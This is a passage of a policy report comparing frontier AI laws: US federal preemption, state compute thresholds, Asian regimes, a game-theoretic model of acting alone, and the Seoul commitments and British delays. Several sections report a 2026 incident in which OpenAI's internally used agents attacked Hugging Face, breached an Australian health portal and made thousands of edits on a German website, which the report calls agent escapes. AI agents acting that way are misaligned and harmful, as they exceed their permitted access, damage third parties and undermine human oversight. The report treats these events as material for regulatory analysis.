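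| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent checks | Developer describes any it uses | None required | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for the biggest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency order |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |

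The daily penalties make a large difference. A developer that went 30 days without a required federal audit could owe $30 million.

In exchange, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this clause has no expiry date.

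The preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties that would replace those state laws. The federal framework and audit requirements would apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, whereas Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. A state therefore could not require a safety framework from a developer just below the federal threshold, even though federal law would not require one either. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so California could probably still bring a nuisance suit like the one against OpenAI.

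On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, though Trahan had not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and cover AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, but that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

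### Should one federal rulebook replace state laws?

Supporters of full preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. A developer releases the same model across the country, so a single strict state can in effect decide what everyone gets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

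That estimate deserves caution because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption, and that figure depends on how much state laws slow adoption. Most of the estimate also has little to do with frontier safety, since the 131 laws cover AI of every kind. The three state frontier laws that the bill targets share the same incident definition, so a company could meet both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

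The cost argument could become stronger if more states act. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. Developers would find it harder to comply with ten states that each define a frontier model differently than with three states that copied one another.

States have also tried to avoid duplication. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York. California's legislators evidently see some value in a single rulebook, because SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject (Kilpatrick, 2025).

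A better case for federal control rests on expertise. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources and political legitimacy to handle national security threats, and that the federal government will usually take the lead. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would also apply nationwide, whereas a state would have to act through its own courts. Under the July text, full preemption would replace fairly light state duties with stricter federal ones.

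But Congress has not enacted those duties, while three states have enacted their own. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, argues that it is unreasonable for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. He does not oppose a national law, and told a conference in February that SB 53 would be a good model for one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

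Full preemption also prevents states from correcting a federal mistake. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this objection to the June draft in Roll Call (2026), warning that it would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". The gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack supports his point. California can change its definition of an incident next year, but under Section 9(b) it would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act.

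Floor preemption would preserve that flexibility, but it would not give industry a single set of rules, and it would create arguments about which law is stricter. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million that has spent $700 million on AI in three years would be "large" in California but not under the July bill. The reverse would be true of a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending. Neither law is stricter overall on who it covers, so the final text will need to explain whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

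### What can the new Congress pass?

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all voted together.

The bill would then need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, which would be hard to win for a bill that their party's president opposed. The current FRONTIER Act will also lapse when this Congress ends, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

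A law that combines audits and incident reporting with some preemption of state law looks more achievable than a ban on advanced AI. Both parties have shown interest in rules for frontier models, and Trump's accord with developers states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. But a deal is most likely to collapse over preemption, because the White House wants a uniform standard while Trahan's revision lets stricter state laws survive.

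The more ambitious proposals are less likely to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Another bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

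The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. These could reveal what happened in the summer's incidents much sooner than a new statute would, but a committee cannot order a developer to fix anything.

### How do compute thresholds age?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year fell below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders may well have assumed, therefore, that these laws covered some models that were below the threshold.

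The cause is progress in training methods. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, to build a model that can find dangerous software flaws. If better methods halve the compute required, the next developer can build an equally dangerous model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above 10^26 operations. But its framework and transparency reports would have to cover only frontier models, and the law defines all four kinds of critical safety incident in terms of frontier models. If a model below the threshold escaped and injured someone, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover many of these models.

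Legislators can revise a numerical threshold, but some have made this harder than others. California's technology department can only recommend a new threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower it.

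Raising the threshold could also make sense. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to train with 10^26 operations, and some of their models will be well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore cover fairly harmless models while missing more capable ones, and raising or lowering it can't solve both problems at once.

| Basis for the threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
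|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^26 operations in SB 53 | Developers can calculate it before training | Better methods produce dangerous models below it |
| Capability | The Sanders–Casar bill's definition, which includes breaking into secured systems | Follows the danger most closely | Needs reliable tests, and the answer may come only after training |
| Spending | AI spending of $1 billion over three years in the FRONTIER Act | Catches companies with large research programmes, however efficient each model is | Accounting disputes; falling costs |
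| Developer size | Annual revenue of $500 million in SB 53 | Easy to audit and spares small companies | Misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing |

Spending seems the best single basis for deciding which companies to regulate. An efficient developer may train each model cheaply, but it still spends heavily on staff, experiments and discarded models. The FRONTIER Act makes only partial use of spending, because a company must also exceed 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue to be covered.

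A model's capabilities are a better basis than compute for deciding how strictly to regulate it. A law could require every developer above a spending threshold to test all its advanced models, and reserve the heaviest duties for models that show dangerous abilities. Agreeing on the tests would be difficult, and governments took up that task at Seoul and then dropped it. Compute would still give early warning of a powerful new model.

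### How do China, South Korea and Japan compare?

China regulates public AI services more tightly than American states do. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a chatbot can launch. Neither the EU nor California has an equivalent approval step.

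The assessment differs in purpose from a frontier safety test. A 2024 technical document that Chinese developers use for it lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. A separate *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control but isn't binding. The 2023 measures also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it came from an unreleased Chinese model.

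South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to American frontier law. Operators of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, alongside other criteria, so the law has the same weakness that is evident from Kaplan's figures.

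The South Korean ministry can investigate companies, enter their premises and order them to correct violations. These powers go further than the EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its risk assessment can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law depends on companies wanting to avoid a public dispute with the ministry.

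Japan has chosen not to impose such duties. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved, but the law sets no fines. Japan can still use its criminal, privacy and copyright laws against misuse.

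| | Does the AI law reach catastrophic risk? | Who enforces it? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Barely: the binding rules concentrate on content and public services | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Warnings, corrections or suspension of a service; fines under related laws, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cybersecurity cases |
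| South Korea | Partly: general safety duties above 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | No specific duties | The government can investigate and advise | None |

The size of the fine is a poor guide to how much control a government has. China's power to keep a product off the market matters far more to a developer than a fine of 10 million yuan, and South Korea's inspectors could learn things that the government would never learn by issuing fines. But none of the three AI laws clearly lets a regulator stop a company from using a dangerous model internally before it reaches the public, a power the FRONTIER Act would create.

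## Can one jurisdiction's law work if others do not follow?

A jurisdiction that adopts a strict frontier AI law bears most of the burden, but people everywhere share the benefit, because safer models also protect users in other countries. The law may also put its developers at a disadvantage to rivals in jurisdictions without one. Whether a government should go ahead alone depends on how large that disadvantage is and how much its law can improve safety by itself.

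### A worked illustration

Two hypothetical jurisdictions, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a strict rule. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Each adopter gives both sides 2 units of safety and loses 1 unit by complying. If only one side adopts the rule, it also loses L units of competitive lead to the other.

If both jurisdictions adopt a rule, each gets 2 units of safety from its own rule and 2 from the other's, and gives up 1, for a net 3. If only one adopts, it gets 2 − 1 − L = 1 − L, and the other gets 2 + L. The table lists A's result first.

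| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3 and 3 | 1 − L and 2 + L |
| A does not adopt | 2 + L and 1 − L | 0 and 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 2 + L by not adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets 1 − L by adopting and 0 by not adopting. In both cases, adopting is better for A if L is below 1, so A doesn't need to know what B will do. With L at 0.5, for example, A gains half a unit even if it acts alone.

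If L is above 1, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not adopting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both adopt than if neither does. With L = 3, each gets 3 if both adopt and 0 if neither does, while a sole adopter gets −2 and the other side gets 5. A summit declaration doesn't change these payoffs, so either government could sign one and still gain by breaking it. Governments that expect to deal with each other for years might cooperate anyway, but only if each can see whether the other has complied.

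The problem changes if a law provides no safety unless both sides adopt one. Suppose each side gets 4 units of safety if both adopt, the cost is still 1, and L = 1.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3 and 3 | −2 and 1 |
| A does not adopt | 1 and −2 | 0 and 0 |

It is now stable for both governments to adopt the rule, because one that dropped out would go from 3 to 1. It is also stable for neither to adopt it, because one that adopted alone would go from 0 to −2. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Each government wants to adopt the rule if it is confident enough that the other will. If A thinks B will adopt with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) from adopting and p from not adopting, so adopting is better when p is above one half.

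A non-binding summit can help by making each government more confident that the other will adopt. If each government's estimate of that chance rises from, say, 40% to 60%, both will adopt, although neither has a legal duty to. But a government that does not intend to adopt has a reason to bluff, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0 if it persuades the other to go first. A published bill or a funded inspectorate is therefore more convincing than a speech.

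### Which case describes frontier AI?

The answer depends partly on the type of danger. If every careless developer adds a separate chance of an accident, a law that covers half of them removes a good part of the risk. But if one dangerous model that anyone can download is enough to cause a catastrophe, regulating its competitors may achieve very little. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, seems to worry about both dangers. He told Mission Local that countless open-source models are already freely available and that many come from overseas.

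Researchers could measure L. They would need to know how many weeks a rule delays a release, and how many customers, investors and engineers the developer loses to unregulated rivals as a result. The gap between competitors matters too, since a three-month evaluation is much less risky for a developer with a two-year lead than for one with a two-month lead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead of China but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Governments that see the race this way will behave as if L is large, even if nobody has measured it.

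L also differs between jurisdictions, unlike in the example. The EU has few frontier developers and therefore little lead to lose, which may partly explain why it was willing to legislate early. The United States and China have the most to lose. California is unusual because many of the leading developers are based there and compete mainly with one another, so a state law that applies equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't put any of them behind the other two.

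Finally, it matters whether governments can observe each other's compliance. Belfield argues that domestic rules on large training runs and data centres could assure a government that no company is secretly training a frontier model on its territory. The international agency Belfield proposes could then reassure other governments. Similarly, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that the planned US-China incident channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents. A national law can therefore provide some of the assurance that would persuade another country to adopt its own.

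### How a large market reduces the loss

A law that covers only domestic developers leaves their foreign rivals free to sell unregulated models in the same market. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, an EU regulation directly binds everyone who operates on the single market, including private companies. France's Mistral and America's OpenAI therefore have the same duties when they sell comparable models in Europe, and Mistral is at a disadvantage only outside Europe.

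This can change the result of the example. Suppose L is 3 when the rule covers only domestic developers, and three-quarters of the sales the two sides compete for are in the regulated market. If the loss is proportional to the sales that escape the rule, covering every model sold in that market reduces L to 0.75, which makes the rule worth adopting even if the other side does not follow.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which criticizes the theory, explains that companies often adopt EU rules even where those rules have no legal force, because they fear exclusion from a large market. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how governments can then adopt the rules too. A Guatemalan company that meets EU standards to keep its European customers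 may lobby its own government to impose the same standards on local competitors. Lawyers call the company's choice a de facto Brussels effect and the resulting national law a de jure one.

The de facto effect depends on whether following a rule worldwide is cheaper than making different versions for different countries, and for frontier AI this varies by rule. A developer that tests a model for biological weapons skills to satisfy the EU has the results for every other country too. Securing the model's weights against theft likewise benefits customers everywhere. But the developer can easily switch a content filter, label or product feature on in one country and off in another. The rules on training, testing and security are therefore the most likely to spread, and they also matter most for catastrophic risk.

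### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of one jurisdiction's frontier AI law spreading to others. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. SB 53 also has some effect abroad, even where no government copies it, because anyone can read the safety frameworks it requires developers to publish. However, laws are easier to copy within a country than between countries, and all three states chose fairly light duties.

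The evidence from Europe is weaker. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the EU's data protection law had changed privacy policies worldwide, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces" in those of language model providers. Only Mistral, a European company, referred to the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act, or about 3 in every 10,000. Some of those mentioned it only to claim that it did not apply.

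Neither study is a good test of the rules for frontier models. A company that evaluates a model for cyber risks has no particular reason to mention this in its privacy policy, and the first study appeared only three months after the duties for general-purpose models began. Most projects on Hugging Face are far from the frontier, and several leading developers don't publish their best models there. Still, the studies suggest that the Act has not yet become a common reference point for ordinary developers the way the data protection law did.

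Companies sometimes prefer to stay out of a market for a while. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases show that a company can treat Europe separately instead of applying European rules everywhere, but they mainly concerned personal data, and comparable delays over the AI Act's frontier duties are hard to find. Google eventually changed Bard and entered the EU market, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean that the law has failed.

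A government that controls access to its market has the least influence over models that developers never sell. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will mostly be more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards, and the gap in capability could grow as the internal models speed up the developers' research. To regulate those models, a government needs authority over the company's offices, staff or data centres. California has this authority over the developers based there and already requires them to send the state their summaries of risk from internal use. The EU can base a developer's fine on its worldwide turnover, but only if the AI Act covers the model.

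### The Hugging Face attack as a test of jurisdiction

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Market access is a weak basis for regulating such a model because the company does not sell it.

OpenAI's agents caused problems in several countries that year. CBS News reported that they had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two US government agencies. According to VOA, Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal. Between May and July, agents also used a German website for software developers to leave each other links and answers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) cites four researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

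The table sets out what each government could do about the attack on Hugging Face under the laws in force in early December 2026.

| Government | Demand information | Order changes | Impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court; a lawsuit is pending | Through a court: $2,500 per violation, and possibly the loss of profits |
| Other US states | Yes, under consumer protection and privacy laws | Through a court, if OpenAI broke a state law | Through a court, if OpenAI broke a state law |
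| US federal government | Yes, through the FTC | Only under general laws, such as those on deceptive practices | Only under general laws |
| European Union | Yes, though OpenAI could dispute whether the AI Act applies | Yes, if the Act applies | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, if the Act applies |

California is in the strongest position because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, where a state court can reach its records and executives. The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and take away any profits from the allegedly risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would protect people in every country, even though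 only California asked for it.

The power to compel answers matters because OpenAI restricted the voluntary investigation, and a subpoena can cover the questions the company excluded. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how competently it had responded. Members of Congress asked for key records and got little.

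The EU's position is less certain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's exemption for research.

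Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes another possible argument for the Commission, since the testing exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions. An attack on a working company had real-world effects, but legislators presumably wrote the real-world exception for planned trials, not for a test that escaped by accident.

If the Act does apply, the Commission has shown that it is willing to fine American companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). However, Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that the new proceedings could increase tensions. If the United States retaliated with tariffs, acting alone would cost the EU more than the example's 1 unit, and a large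 market would not protect it from that cost.

The German case shows how a foreign regulator can learn things that a developer's home state does not. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to reporters that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about its agents' use of the website. According to Mission Local, California's frontier law, SB 53, didn't cover that incident, so the state had no right to a report under it. Europe's broader reporting duty may explain the difference, although OpenAI could also have reported voluntarily.

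Regulators can also share what they learn with other governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. One government's power to demand information from companies could then help governments that lack it. Some American state laws make this harder by restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal models.

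A country such as Australia, where OpenAI has customers but not its headquarters, depends heavily on that kind of cooperation. Its police could investigate a hack under ordinary criminal law, but they would probably need American help to obtain the company's internal records. No government in the table had authority to approve the test before it began. One jurisdiction's law could therefore help establish what had happened and perhaps change what OpenAI did next, but it could not have prevented the attack.

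### Would strict laws drive developers away?

The warnings about relocation come largely from companies that oppose the laws. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Nobody could test this prediction, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Since then, no major frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, including by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security. A company preparing to leave would be unlikely to ask for that. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and demands fairly little, so we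 can't infer from its record how developers would respond to a law that could delay their releases.

The risk also depends on how a law is written. If its duties apply to every model sold in a market, a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters, because it still has to comply or give up those customers. Duties that depend on where a developer works are easier to escape. This makes internal models harder to regulate. They aren't sold, so a government can't rely on access to its market and needs the developer to be within its territory. Moving thousands of researchers would be slow and expensive, but a company could train or test a model in a data centre abroad. A rule on internal models would work better if it covered everything a locally based company does, wherever its computers are.

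### What is known about costs and conflicting rules?

The $600 billion that the Computer & Communications Industry Association expects preemption to save is a poor guide to L because it doesn't measure what developers spend on compliance. It is also not an independent estimate, because Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, based it on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast.

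Belfield, who favours regulation, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what companies spend on developing a frontier model, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so only once or twice a year. The estimate is plausible for paperwork and testing, but it dates from 2024 and Belfield did not measure the cost. Leading developers now release models more often, and a few weeks' delay to each release could cost them far more than the tests. An independent study would need to count both staff time and delays, which Belfield's estimate does not do.

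The rules also burden countries that had no say in them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* warns that Guatemala may need to invest heavily in technology, staff and changes to its laws to meet European AI rules, or lose access to the EU market. It associates the Brussels effect with "regulatory imperialism". This is a serious objection to the Act's rules for ordinary AI products, but it has less force against the duties for frontier developers, because Guatemala has no such developers and would benefit if developers elsewhere tested their models more carefully.

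Complaints about conflicting rules are often about rules that merely differ, which is a much smaller problem. In May 2026 the same trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". The governor signed it anyway. Fragmentation does raise costs, since a company may have to prepare several versions of the same report. But the company can usually obey all the laws by following the strictest, as with the states' incident deadlines.

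Rules conflict directly when one government demands what another forbids, which is most likely to happen with sensitive information. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the state's emergency services office must leave out of its reports to the legislature and governor anything that would endanger national security or that federal law prohibits it from including. Conflicts between countries have no equally simple solution. Suppose the United States made it illegal to show foreign officials the results of certain cyberweapon tests, and the European Commission then demanded those results under the AI Act. A developer would have to break one of the two laws unless the governments agreed on what it could disclose.

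## Do voluntary commitments lead to binding law or delay it?

At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a kind of document they had invented themselves. Legislators in Europe, California and New York all started from these frameworks when they wrote their laws, which makes the laws less likely to conflict. Britain helped to obtain the companies' promise but still has no frontier AI law of its own.

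### How did a company document become a legal duty?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the early frameworks shared components including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment. The Seoul commitments cover each of these. Later texts kept the framework but changed what it must contain.

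| Text | What the thresholds are for | If risks stay too high | Outside checks | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from 2023 | Show when a model needs new safeguards | Halt deployment until the safeguards are ready | Up to the company | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Mark where a risk becomes "intolerable", with reasons and examples | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model "at all" | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Reputation |
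| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Mark which systemic risks are acceptable | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties apply anyway |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | No ban, but the developer must follow its own framework | Describe any it uses | Up to $1 million per violation |
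| New York's RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | As in California | As in California | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

California's law made the duty to follow the framework much stronger. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The Seoul companies also promised to adhere to theirs, but no state official could sue them for failing to. The companies agreed to share sensitive details with their home governments "as appropriate", whereas California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

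Thresholds are weaker under SB 53 than they were at Seoul, where they were limits on risk. Under SB 53, a threshold only helps a developer recognise a dangerous capability, and the developer can release a model that crosses it provided the developer does whatever its framework prescribes.

The state laws left out the promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. But California could sue a company for breaking such a promise in its own framework, which gives companies a reason to remove it. The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it gave competition as the reason.

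New York's law also lost the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState. The amendment also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, Morrison Foerster notes. Legislators did not think that publishing documents would be enough. They wrote in their findings, in the text from the New York State Senate, that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

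### Did the Seoul summit cause these laws?

Some of the borrowing is documented. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Velasco and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice built on the summits' commitments, though they wrote while the Code was still a draft. New York's borrowing from California is the clearest case. MultiState reports that negotiators replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's.

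The link between Seoul and California is less direct. The California State Assembly committee's analysis traces SB 53 to a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. Both the Seoul text and SB 53 mention international standards and best practice, but such language is common in technology policy and doesn't prove that one copied the other.

The Seoul summit probably influenced California's legislation by prompting companies to publish safety frameworks. The legislature treated these frameworks as an existing industry practice, and most of the twelve published by then had first appeared around the Seoul deadline. (The count excludes similar documents from IBM and Samsung that METR mentions.) Without that deadline, legislators would have had fewer examples to cite, and companies could more easily have called the requirement an unreasonable burden.

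All three jurisdictions would probably have passed some kind of law without the Seoul summit. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, including its duties on the most capable models, in March 2024, two months before the summit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and only later adopted California's wording.

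The Seoul commitments are therefore more likely to have affected the laws' contents than their existence. They may have made a light law easier to pass, since companies could hardly object to publishing a document they had already promised to publish. They may also have made a light law look sufficient, although Newsom's veto better explains why California's second bill required less.

### Did pledges delay a law in Britain?

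The opposite claim is that a pledge lets ministers postpone legislation, because they can point to the pledge when asked for a law. Britain is a good test because its officials helped secure the Seoul commitments and its ministers later promised binding law.

The British government was already reluctant to legislate before the first summit. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government called specific rules for large AI models "premature". Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", though he thought companies should not be left to assess their own models. His government set up the AI Safety Institute to test the companies' models. By February 2024 the government expected every country to want mandatory rules eventually, but it proposed none.

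The Seoul commitments then gave officials another reason to wait. Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). A month earlier, Politico had reported that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test models before release had not yet done so.

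The Labour Party promised to go further. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said it would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require companies to release safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. The party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

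Labour then changed its plans several times. It first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. In June 2025 Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that the government had postponed this bill to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle, by then technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were already fighting the government. The broader bill was bound to be harder to pass than one about testing a few companies' models.

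Neither bill appeared. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) criticised the government for not publishing a consultation it had announced the previous autumn. That month, the minister for AI argued that the institute needed no new statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

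This history supports only a weak version of the claim. The technology department used the Seoul pledges to answer a question about legislation, but the reported reasons for the later delays were investment, relations with Washington and copyright. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames "competing priorities". The pledges also didn't stop California or New York from legislating.

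Britain's weaker bargaining position probably matters more. Ritchie and colleagues warn that because the British market is much smaller than the EU's, companies might leave it if Britain imposed requirements they did not already meet. Public opinion doesn't explain the delay, since 88% of Britons in a survey cited by Mediafax wanted the government to be able to stop the use of AI products that pose serious risks.

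Voluntary testing may have delayed the law more than the Seoul frameworks did. As long as companies let the institute examine their models, ministers could argue that it didn't need a legal right to do so. That access may not be reliable. In October 2026 ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had "once again" received major American models before release, which implies that its access had been interrupted.

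### What is the Burnham government's position?

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, just as OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round the authorities, and would let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build it (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The government declined to support the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

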